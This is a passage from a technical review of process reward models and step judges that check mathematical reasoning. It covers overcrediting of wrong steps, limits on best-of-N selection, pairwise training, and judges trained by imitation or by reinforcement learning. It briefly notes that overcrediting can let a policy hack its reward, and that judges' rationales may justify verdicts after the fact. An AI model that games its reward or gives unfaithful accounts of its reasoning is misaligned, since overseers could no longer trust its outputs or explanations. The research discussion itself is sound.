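The Skywork column is less informative than the Llama columns because selection with the full input gained only 2.1 points there, which leaves little room for an effect to show. Without the question, the Llama PRM kept 6.3 of the 8.2 points it gained with the full input, and the ORM kept 7.4 of 10.4. With another problem's question, both did slightly worse than no selection. The ORM behaves much like the PRM, so step labels probably don't cause the pattern.

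The evidence supports a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models assess whether a solution is internally coherent without verifying that its reasoning answers the question. A solution usually restates the question, as steps 1 and 2 of the fraction example do, so a careful mathematician could find the error in step 4 without seeing the original problem. We would therefore expect removing the question to change the score only slightly, whether the checker is good or shallow.

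The edits to the numbers even count against the strong conclusion. If the question says 9 where it used to say 7, a solution that uses 7 is no longer correct, and its score ought to change. To the PRM, this looks like a solution that copied the question wrongly and then reasoned without fault, which is where relying on coherence alone would do the most harm. The large shifts suggest that the Skywork PRM does compare the solution with the question when it has one. (The plots show only the size of the change, so a reader can't confirm that the scores went down.)

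The effect of missing steps is also hard to interpret, because a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success should give a different score halfway through a solution than at the end. None of the edits inserted a false statement into an otherwise complete solution, so the study doesn't show whether these models can tell a plausible false step from a true one.

The results may not carry over to other PRMs either. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) swapped the questions and found that the score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM typically fell by about 0.8, while the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B hardly changed.

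### Wrong steps with high scores

A PRM can show where a solution went wrong only if it gives wrong steps low scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs often don't. It calls this problem overcrediting and traces it partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are.

Much of the gap between these two figures arises because Lightman and colleagues preferred to label solutions with wrong answers. In a small early phase without this selection, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly. Labelling also usually stopped at the first error, so most flawed solutions contribute only one negative label, however many mistakes they contain. The flawed fraction solution, for example, would add three positive labels and one negative.

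Correct steps are in the majority even when the labelling doesn't stop early. In the rubric study by Xie and colleagues, a language model judged every step in about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It judged 62% of all steps correct, and about half the steps in solutions with wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues found that 70.2% of their rollout labels were positive under the absolute-value rule. In early experiments, their judge could score well by answering "correct" most of the time, so they discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal in size.

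The imbalance matters most for steps the PRM can't classify reliably. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish between the steps in a group, and 73.1% of them are correct. The score that minimises the cross-entropy loss for the group is then 0.731. This is a sensible estimate, but it is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the PRM accepts every step in the group, including the 26.9% that are wrong.

The next table shows how often several models accept correct steps and reject incorrect ones on PRMBench, using figures from Agrawal et al. and Song et al.

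| Model | Type | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step scorer | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | Step scorer | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | Step scorer | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Step scorer | 30.1 | 79.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Step judge | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | Step judge | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 82.9 | 58.2 |

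Agrawal and colleagues describe overcrediting as a failing of both step scorers and step judges, but GenPRM-7B has the opposite problem and rejects almost half of the correct steps. Skywork's PRM rejects even more, although Song and colleagues give it an overall score of 36.2 alongside these rejection rates and 65.1 in their main results. A different cut-off might explain the discrepancy.

The comparison depends on the cut-off. Averaging the two rates gives 63.0 for Qwen's PRM and 63.1 for GenPRM-7B, so by this measure they are equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones. They differ in how readily they accept a step. A higher cut-off would make Qwen's PRM accept fewer wrong steps but also reject more right ones.

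PRMBench may also overstate the problem, because it counts true but redundant steps as wrong, while a PRM trained to judge correctness should accept them. Qwen's PRM has a PRMScore of only 49.0 on redundant steps, compared with 78.5 on false claims made with great confidence. On ProcessBench, where the policies made the errors themselves, Agrawal and colleagues found that the same PRM still fails to locate the first error in 29% of flawed grade-school solutions and about 45% of flawed Olympiad-level ones.

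Accuracy also varies with the position of the error. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B caught more errors late in a solution than early on, whereas general-purpose commercial models did about equally well throughout. The PRMs' pattern could arise without better error detection if their scores tended to fall as a solution went on, because they would then reject more late steps, whether correct or not.

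### How false acceptances limit best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues prove a result about best-of-N for a scorer that simply accepts or rejects each complete solution. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are right, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A random sample is right and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The total share of accepted solutions is

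q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

All accepted solutions have the same score, so the user picks one of them at random. The chance that the scorer accepts none of the N samples is (1 − q)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows. The chance that the chosen solution is right therefore approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

If 30% of samples are right and the scorer never rejects a right one (p = 0.3, b = 0), a false acceptance rate of a = 0.69 limits the chance of selecting a right sample to about 0.38. At a = 0.47, the limit is about 0.48. Extra samples soon stop helping. With a = 0.69, four samples bring the chance to within 0.001 of the limit.

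Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false acceptances limit performance, while false rejections only slow progress towards that limit. They prove this for two extreme cases. With no false rejections (b = 0) and some false acceptances (a above zero), the limit is below 1. With no false acceptances (a = 0), the limit is 1 for any b below 1, because every accepted answer is right and the user only needs to draw enough samples to get one. But when a is above zero, as it is for every model in the table, false rejections also lower the limit. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.47, raising b from 0 to 0.127 lowers it from 0.48 to 0.44.

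Writing the limit as odds makes the relationship clearer. The odds that the chosen solution is right approach

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − b) / a],

so the scorer multiplies the policy's own odds of success by (1 − b)/a. Halving the share of right solutions that it accepts does exactly as much damage as doubling its false acceptance rate. A milder asymmetry does survive. For any scorer that does better than chance, a is smaller than 1 − b, so adding one percentage point to a changes the ratio by more than adding one point to b. At a = 0.69 and b = 0.04, it matters about 1.4 times as much.

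The rates in this formula are for whole solutions, so the step-level rates from PRMBench can't replace them directly. Suppose a scorer accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its mistakes at different steps are independent. With the rates of Qwen's PRM, a ten-step solution with no errors would pass 62% of the time, making b 0.38 instead of 0.05. A solution with one wrong step would pass 45% of the time, making a 0.45 instead of 0.69. In practice, the scorer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing problem can affect several steps at once, so the solution-level rates need to be measured separately.

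Most PRMs also return graded scores, and best-of-N then picks the highest-scoring solution instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. The limit then depends on whether the very highest scores go to right or wrong solutions, which can't be determined from a and b at a single cut-off. The formula also doesn't describe weighted majority voting, which Agrawal and colleagues used in their own selection experiments.

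### Training a PRM on pairs of steps

To reduce overcrediting, Agrawal and colleagues developed PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), a way of training a PRM to rank a right step above a wrong one. Each training example contains a problem, the steps so far and two candidates for the next step. If the right candidate scores r⁺ and the wrong one r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that after step 3 of the fraction problem, the PRM gives 0.85 to the correct line, 5x = 6x − 14, and 0.80 to the false one, 5x = 6x − 7. The pairwise loss is 0.67, and it would fall to 0.36 if the gap widened from 0.05 to 0.85. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the steps separately. It gives a loss of 0.16 for the correct line and 1.61 for the false one, so most of the training pressure goes into pushing the 0.80 towards zero.

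The argument for training on pairs is that a PRM's users mostly need a ranking. Guided search compares candidates for the same step, and only their order affects which ones it keeps. In a standard form of reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point, the best policy's preference between two steps depends on the difference between their rewards. But shifting both scores by the same amount leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. The loss is therefore less suited to finding errors with a fixed cut-off.

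PRM800K yielded about 26,000 suitable pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000, without any new human labels, by using later steps of a solution as wrong candidates for earlier positions. In a correct solution to the fraction problem, for example, x = 14 could serve as the wrong candidate immediately after step 2, even though it is true, because the work that justifies it comes later. This method teaches the PRM to reject steps that skip ahead as well as steps that are false.

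Training moved from easy pairs, where the right step already scored much higher, to pairs where it scored only slightly higher. The researchers dropped pairs in which the wrong step scored higher, including the clearest cases of overcrediting, because they considered such pairs too hard to learn from reliably.

They started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and measured the results on PRMBench. The last column is the ratio from the best-of-N formula, calculated with step-level rates. It is used here only to combine the two error rates.

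| Training | False acceptance, a (%) | False rejection, b (%) | PRMScore | (1 − b)/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original PRM) | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 | 1.38 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 | 1.40 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 | 1.52 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 | 1.53 |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 | 1.85 |

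PRISM cut false acceptances by 22 points but tripled false rejections. The ratio still improved, so a stricter cut-off doesn't fully explain the gain. Much of the gain comes from the pairwise loss, since training on 12,000 pairs with that loss helped more than training on 132,000 with cross-entropy. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard added little. The same method reduced false acceptances in ReasonEval-7B from 78.8% to 61.7%, while false rejections rose to 13.6%.

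The cross-entropy row also gives little support to the idea that uneven labels are the main cause of overcrediting. Every pair has one right step and one wrong step, so this training data was balanced, yet false acceptances fell by only 2.3 points. However, further training on balanced data may not undo a bias learned earlier. The imbalance in PRM800K can't be the direct cause of the original PRM's errors, because the Qwen team trained that model on its own filtered labels.

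PRISM's gains on PRMBench come from particular kinds of fault. By the last round of training, the score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, for missing conditions from 57.7 to 62.4, and for redundant steps from 49.1 to 53.5. The average for the soundness group, which covers false statements and contradictions, was 71.0 both before and after. We would expect these results if the PRM had mainly learned from the added pairs that a true statement can come at the wrong point. They are much weaker evidence that the PRM got better at recognising false mathematics.

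The ProcessBench results fit this reading. Agrawal and colleagues report better F1 scores on both benchmarks in their abstract, but the average ProcessBench score across the four problem sets fell by about 0.7 points. On the OlympiadBench problems, PRISM located the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed 72.6% of flawless ones, down from 85.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains over the original PRM of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and 22% in guided search. They tested on 100 MATH problems, problems from the 2024 AIME competition and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy improved on the programming tasks even though the training pairs came only from mathematics.

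Agrawal and colleagues also used each PRM as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where overcrediting can lead to reward hacking. The policy trained with PRISM solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 31.2% for the policy trained with the original PRM. It also did better on MATH (15.8% against 14.2%) and on AMC competition problems (9.6% against 3.6%, or eight correct answers against three if the set has 83 problems), but slightly worse on two other sets. The paper gives no scores for the policy before training, so the comparison shows which PRM was the better reward but not whether either one improved the policy.

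## Judges that write a rationale before the verdict

A step judge's written analysis becomes part of the input from which it produces its score.

### One judgement from start to finish

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, describe a judge of the same name that handles one step at a time. Suppose it has reached step 4 of the flawed fraction solution, 5x = 6x − 7. Its input consists of the problem, steps 1 to 3, the rationales it wrote for those steps, and step 4 itself. Its rationale for step 4 might read:

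> This step expands the bracket in 5x = 2(3x − 7). The 2 multiplies both terms: 2 × 3x = 6x and 2 × 7 = 14. The right-hand side should therefore be 6x − 14. The solution has 6x − 7, which leaves the 7 unmultiplied, so the step is wrong.

GenPRM also writes a short Python script to test the step, for example by evaluating 2(3x − 7) and 6x − 7 at x = 1. The system runs the script and adds the output, −8 and −1, to the text. The judge then gives its verdict, "Yes" for a correct step or "No" for a wrong one.

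The score is the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes" at that point:

rₜ = P(Yes | p, s₁, …, sₜ, v₁, …, vₜ),

where vᵢ is the rationale for step i, including any program output. After the rationale above, nearly all the probability would go to "No", and the score might be 0.03. If the rationale had instead repeated the faulty expansion and agreed with it, the same step might have scored 0.97. The score therefore depends heavily on which rationale the judge happened to write.

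ThinkPRM, a judge introduced by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reward Models That Think*, checks all the steps in one continuous text and labels each one correct or incorrect. The system then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and calculates P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] as a single score for everything the policy has written so far. In guided search, that score can rank candidate next steps. In best-of-N, it covers the whole solution, so the user doesn't need a rule for combining step scores.

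Both designs keep the earlier rationales in context, so mistakes can spread. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM marks a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect, an effect they call "step label interference".

### Several judgements of the same step

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a judge can assess the same step several times and write a different rationale each time. Zhao and colleagues average the resulting scores and accept the step if the average is above 0.5. If four judgements of step 4 give 0.02, 0.04, 0.97 and 0.03, the average is 0.27, so the judge rejects the step even though one rationale missed the slip.

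Counting verdicts gives the same result here, three to one against the step. The two methods can disagree when some scores are close to 0.5. A step with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.02 would pass a vote by two to one, but its average score is 0.39. Scores near 0.5 are uncommon in practice, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a finished rationale tend to be close to 0 or 1. Khalifa and colleagues list this as a weakness, since a single judgement gives little indication of how doubtful the step is. Averaging over several rationales partly corrects this.

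More judgements help only with errors that vary from one rationale to the next. If a judge is right about a step 70% of the time and its judgements are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. We therefore expect the benefit to level off once voting has removed the random errors. Khalifa and colleagues found that averaging eight judgements was hardly better than averaging four when ThinkPRM selected solutions to MATH problems.

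### The case for judges

The argument for writing a rationale combines four separate premises:

- **More computation per step.** A scorer reads the solution once, while a judge can redo a calculation, try a special case or go back over its own work.
- **Existing ability.** Language models already know how to work through mathematics in writing. A judge uses that ability directly, whereas a scorer has to compress it into one number.
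- **Fewer labels.** If the base model can already check a step, training only has to teach it the format and how strict to be.
- **A checkable reason.** A person can read the rationale and decide whether the objection is sound.

A judge could need few labels and still be less accurate than a scorer trained on many labels, or it could be more accurate only because it uses more computation.

### Training on a thousand rationales

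The main evidence on labels is ThinkPRM, in which Khalifa and colleagues first tried using thinking models as judges without training them. Many of the outputs were unusable. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, some gave the verdict in the wrong format, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. One judge kept repeating the same few sentences about the definition of a simple function. Accurate analyses were usually under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

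A judge could also complete its analysis and then give a verdict that didn't match it. An untrained 14-billion-parameter judge wrote that an incorrect geometry solution was "a bit hand-wavy" and had gaps in its justification, then accepted it "with some reservations".

To build a training set, the researchers had a larger thinking model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write four rationales for each full or partial solution they took from PRM800K. They kept a rationale only if it followed the required format, was no longer than 4,096 tokens and gave every step the same label as the human annotators had. They stopped once they had 1,000 rationales, divided almost equally between correct and incorrect solutions. These contained about 8,100 step labels, 92% of them positive. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on this set took an hour and a half on one GPU.

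The table shows the effect on ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems.

| Base model | F1 before training | Unusable outputs before | F1 after training | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

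These F1 scores appear to measure yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, because random guessing would score 39.1. They can't be compared with the usual ProcessBench scores, which require the judge to locate the first error.

Much of the smallest model's improvement must come from learning to finish and give a readable verdict. Part of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain could come from a better prompt. Asking the untrained model for the position of the first wrong step, instead of a yes or no, raised its F1 from 72.8 to 77.7. Measured against that higher score, training added 9.6 points rather than 14.5. The largest model produced more unusable outputs after training than before. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that their lightweight training method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, was not enough for it.

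They also trained step scorers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM used about 1% as many labels, or 8,100, and scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. That count includes only the labels in the rationales they kept. They also needed human labels to reject the other rationales, so a developer starting from nothing would need more than 8,100. The method also requires a capable model to write the rationales.

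ThinkPRM also did well at choosing solutions and guiding search. In best-of-N selection on 100 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME competition, the 14-billion-parameter version matched or beat the scorer at every sample size. In guided search on the MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat its scorer counterpart by about 5 points, and averaging four judgements added more than 5 points. It also beat RLHFlow's 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek scorer by more than 7 points when the search kept 16 partial solutions.

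The scorer may have been at a disadvantage in best-of-N because Khalifa and colleagues used its score for the last step as the whole solution's score. This rule suits rollout labels better than human labels such as those in PRM800K.

### Physics questions and programs

Khalifa and colleagues also tested both designs outside mathematics, without further training. ThinkPRM led the scorer by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers conclude that scorers are fragile when the subject changes and judges generalise much better.

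The tests are small. If the margins are percentage points, they amount to about seven physics questions and nine programs. The physics margin was also measured at the largest sample size, 32 solutions per question, where the scorer's accuracy fell sharply.

A bigger difficulty is that the scorer had trained on 98,000 mathematical solutions and the judge on 1,000, so the scorer may have transferred badly because it had specialised further in mathematics rather than because it wrote no rationale. Consistent with this, another version of ThinkPRM that the researchers trained on 65,000 rationales got better at selecting MATH solutions but worse on the tasks outside mathematics. A fairer test would give both designs the same amount of training and cover more subjects, as a later comparison across 14 domains does.

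### How much the rationale itself adds

To isolate the effect of the rationale, researchers need to train two models on the same labels and have only one write an analysis. Zhao and colleagues did this with GenPRM.

To create their labels, they sampled up to 2,048 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH training problems. They estimated each step's value from 32 to 128 rollouts, with the most rollouts for the hardest problems, and labelled the steps by the value-ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a test script for each step. Consensus filtering removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples.

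| Model | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| 7B, same data, no rationale | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scorer, about 344,000 examples) | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one judgement | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scorer, about 344,000 examples) | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight judgements | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, one judgement | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight judgements | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, no training as a judge | 83.7 |

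With the same labels, writing a rationale before the verdict added about 15 points. Voting over eight judgements added another 5, and more on harder problems. Most of the improvement over earlier PRMs came from finding more of the wrong steps.

Extra computation during judging can't explain all of the 15-point difference. GenPRM also learned from QwQ-32B's written explanations, which contain far more information than a yes or no per step, and the version without rationales never saw them. The Qwen scorer of the same size came within 2 points of a single GenPRM judgement by using about 15 times as many examples. This is stronger evidence for the premise about labels than for the idea that a scorer can't reach the same accuracy.

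The last row of the table supports the premise about existing ability. QwQ-32B had no training as a judge, yet it scored higher than the GenPRM of the same size, even when GenPRM had eight votes. OpenAI's o1-mini, also untrained for the task, scored 87.9. According to Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, specialised judges go out of date quickly because general models keep getting better at solving problems and therefore at checking solutions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a similar advantage in general judging tasks, where models that reason first average 84.45 on a multilingual benchmark, against 75.57 for models that don't.

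Running code mattered less to GenPRM's performance than the written analysis. With eight judgements, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, one trained only on code scored 69.6, and the full version scored 79.3 with its code switched off and 80.5 with it on. The labelling rule also made only a modest difference. With ordinary hard labels, a single judgement scored 73.2 instead of 75.2.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result on ProcessBench. They made their labels without human annotators or known answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times. They took a majority vote on every step, then randomly chose one of the checks that agreed with the majority throughout. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves,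 and their labels matched 89% of the voted labels, compared with 76% of the labels from a single check.

They then trained one model to give only the step verdicts and another to write a rationale before each verdict. The model without rationales scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and the one with rationales scored 65.7. They tried six ways of making the labels, including one that gave the checking model the correct answer, and writing rationales lowered the average score every time, by between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

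The most likely explanation is the choice of base model. GenPRM started from models that had already learned to write long reasoning with checks and corrections, while ScalePRM started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not. If a model reasons poorly, writing a rationale can lead it to a wrong verdict when it would otherwise have given the correct one. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a reasoning model might improve their judge. But the two studies also differ in their data and model sizes, so they don't prove that the base model is responsible.

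The rationale did help when the researchers used the two models as reward models in reinforcement learning. The policy earned the reward if its solution followed the required format and received a final verdict of "Yes". Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the policy solved 47.4% of problems when its reward model wrote rationales and 44.1% when it didn't. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and on both the difference was a single problem. Averages over 16 attempts per problem are more reliable, and by that measure the policy whose reward model wrote rationales scored higher on all six benchmarks, by 4.9 points overall.

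A model can therefore be worse at locating errors in ProcessBench and still provide a better reward. The reward depended only on the overall verdict, and the solutions changed as the policy learned, whereas ProcessBench uses fixed solutions.

### Cost and equal budgets

A judge can use more computation to check a solution than the policy used to write it. Comparisons that give a scorer and a judge the same number of solutions don't account for this extra computation, which the user of the scorer could have used to generate more solutions.

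Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the two approaches with equal compute. Their models scored whole solutions instead of steps. Writing 32 solutions to a 2025 AIME problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter model added 2%, while having Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge, check each one once added more than 150%, about 76 times as much.

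Heimdall is about 21 times as large as the scorer, so most of that factor of 76 reflects its size. The remaining factor of three or four is a better guide to how much writing the analysis adds. Waiting time increases more, because a model reads text in parallel but writes it one token at a time. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first. Letting the model skip the reasoning when it was confident reduced the average time by 27%.

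In Montgomery and colleagues' study, the scorer alone did worse than a majority vote. With 32 solutions per problem, picking the highest-scoring one solved 60.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 66.6% for the vote. Weighting the vote by the scores solved 68.8%. At equal compute budgets, combining the scorer with voting beat the judge by as much as 15.3 points. The judge did better only above about 22 minutes per problem on one high-end GPU, when extra solutions had stopped helping much.

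Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with GenPRM on problems from the 2023 AMC competition. When they counted all the tokens, majority voting without a judge was more accurate than GenPRM at small budgets and less accurate at large ones. Extra computation on judging is therefore worthwhile mainly after the policy has produced enough solutions to include a correct one.

ThinkPRM does better than an untrained judge when both have the same token budget. On 200 Omni-MATH problems from ProcessBench, Khalifa and colleagues prompted each judge to recheck its work with questions such as "Did I miss something?". ThinkPRM kept improving as its analysis got longer, while the untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM also scored 15 F1 points higher than the scorer, but the scorer couldn't use the additional computation, so the result doesn't show which design makes better use of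 a fixed budget.

### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict can still accept wrong steps or reject correct ones. Zhou and colleagues give an example of each error from Qwen3-8B. In a problem about bandages, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The judge repeated the solution's arithmetic rather than redoing it, and accepted the step. In another problem, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of a quibble about which side was the length.

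On PRMBench, GenPRM-7B was much stricter than ThinkPRM-7B. This strictness helps explain why GenPRM finds so many errors, but it can't fully explain its ProcessBench score, because that score also falls when a model rejects flawless solutions.

Zhou and colleagues adjusted a judge's strictness without retraining it. They recorded its internal activations at the paragraph break just before it assessed a wrong step, then subtracted the average for steps it went on to accept from the average for steps it rejected. Adding this difference to the activations at each paragraph break made the judge find more errors but pass fewer flawless solutions, much as raising the cut-off does for a scorer.

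To improve both rates, they trained a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a solution was correct, and made the judge stricter or more lenient accordingly. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this scored 3.7 points higher on ProcessBench than voting among several judgements, with a quarter of the computation. Because the intervention takes effect before the judge writes about the step, the rationale may partly justify a verdict the model has already reached.

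### Checking a stated error

The benefit of a checkable reason is clearest when the judge rejects a step. Rahman and colleagues include a sample rationale about a savings problem in which a solution gives (1.0175)²⁰ as 1.419067, whereas the rationale puts it at about 1.41478. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a few seconds, without following the rest of the solution.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested whether a stated error is easier to check than a whole solution. In their system, OSVerify, one model searches a proof, whole and in pieces, and lists possible errors. Another examines each proposed error alongside the full proof and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the result. OSVerify rejects the proof if it confirms at least one serious error.

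On a set of research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging stated errors than whole proofs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 for stated errors and 0.68 for whole proofs. The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, since some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss. A comparison of two systems on whole proofs is more convincing. Nie and colleagues set each system's cut-off so that it rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs. Voting among 16 judgements then caught 35.9% of the invalid ones, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the test set itself, which probably inflates both figures.

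The improvement matters most when people have to review whatever the system accepts. With p as the share of valid proofs and a and b as the false acceptance and false rejection rates, the number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)a / [p(1 − b)].

If one proof in ten is valid and b is 0.05, this comes to 7.1 with voting and 5.0 with OSVerify. Taking more votes doesn't close the gap. When Nie and colleagues tried up to 64 judgements per proof, the share of invalid proofs caught levelled off.

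They also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It reported mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. The experts could check each reported mistake directly, whether or not the written explanation reflected how the model had found it. A rationale that approves a step is much harder to check, because if the model missed an error, the rationale may never mention it.

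## Training a step judge by reinforcement learning

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learned by imitating a larger model's rationales. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own rationales, and training makes those that end in the right verdict more likely.

### Why imitation may stall

Imitation trains a judge to match example rationales, most of whose wording is easy to match. In the rationale for step 4 of the fraction problem, the verdict depends on calculating that 2 × 7 is 14, but most of the wording would be the same if the judge had multiplied incorrectly. Because the training loss averages over all the words, it can fall a long way while the judge still gets that calculation wrong. The examples also include only successful judgements, so a judge that habitually copies the solution's arithmetic is never trained on the wrong verdicts this causes.

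Xiong and colleagues tried training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of their judge, StepWiser, by imitation. They used rejection sampling, in which they sampled many judgements, kept those with the right verdict and fine-tuned the model on them. The training loss soon stopped falling. The judge scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 24.1 of a step scorer trained on labels from the same source. They concluded that offline methods, which train on a fixed set of judgements, are not enough for this task.

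### Rewarding the verdict

StepWiser, which Meta researchers introduced in August 2025, judges one chunk of reasoning at a time. Its input is the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk. It is prompted to state the new chunk's goal, check the logic and calculations, and then answer "Positive" if the chunk has no mistakes and "Negative" otherwise. Unlike GenPRM, it isn't given its earlier rationales, so a mistaken rationale can't directly influence the next one.

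The training chunks came from solutions to 40,000 mathematics problems. Xiong and colleagues chose problems that the policy solved in some but not all of its 16 attempts. For each chunk, the judge writes four judgements. A judgement earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the chunk's rollout label and 0 if it doesn't.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each judgement with the others for the same chunk. The advantage of judgement j is

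Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the chunk is the false step 4, which is labelled negative. Three of the four judgements end in "Negative", and the fourth repeats the faulty expansion and ends in "Positive". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The three correct judgements each get an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes every token in the correct judgements more likely and every token in the wrong one less likely. If only one judgement had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73, so a rare success has a large effect.

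The reward does not depend on the content of the rationale. A judgement that reaches "Negative" through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that finds the missing 14. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewarding only the outcome leads to after-the-fact justification in judges that predict which of two answers people prefer.

When all four verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that chunk. If a judge is right about a chunk with probability 0.9, four independent verdicts agree 66% of the time, and at 0.99 they agree 96% of the time. In early runs, Xiong and colleagues found that the judge's outputs quickly lost their variety, especially at 7 billion parameters, and progress stopped after about 200 updates. GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on increases to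 28% and kept the limit on decreases at 20%, which lets unusual wordings become common more quickly.

The full run had 800 updates with 1,024 judging tasks each and produced about 3.3 million judgements. Training the 7-billion-parameter judge took about five days on eight A100 GPUs, which brings the total to about 152 GPU-days when the 14 days of labelling are included. ThinkPRM's fine-tuning took only an hour and a half on one GPU, not counting the work of writing and filtering its rationales.

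### Separating the causes

StepWiser differs from an ordinary step scorer in its training method and its use of a rationale. Xiong and colleagues removed these features one at a time, using value-ratio labels throughout. The last two columns give the 7-billion-parameter model's average results over the four problem sets in ProcessBench.

| Training | Score, 1.5B | Score, 7B | First errors found, 7B (%) | Flawless solutions passed, 7B (%) |
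|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned step scorer | 24.1 | 35.7 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Imitation, with rationale | 23.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, no rationale | 34.3 | 47.9 | 39.8 | 61.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rationale | 36.2 | 60.5 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| The same, without balancing | not reported | 47.9 | 35.8 | 72.8 |

(The two percentages for the fine-tuned scorer come from the paper's appendix, which gives that scorer 38.7 instead of 35.7. Differences of a few points may therefore mean little.)

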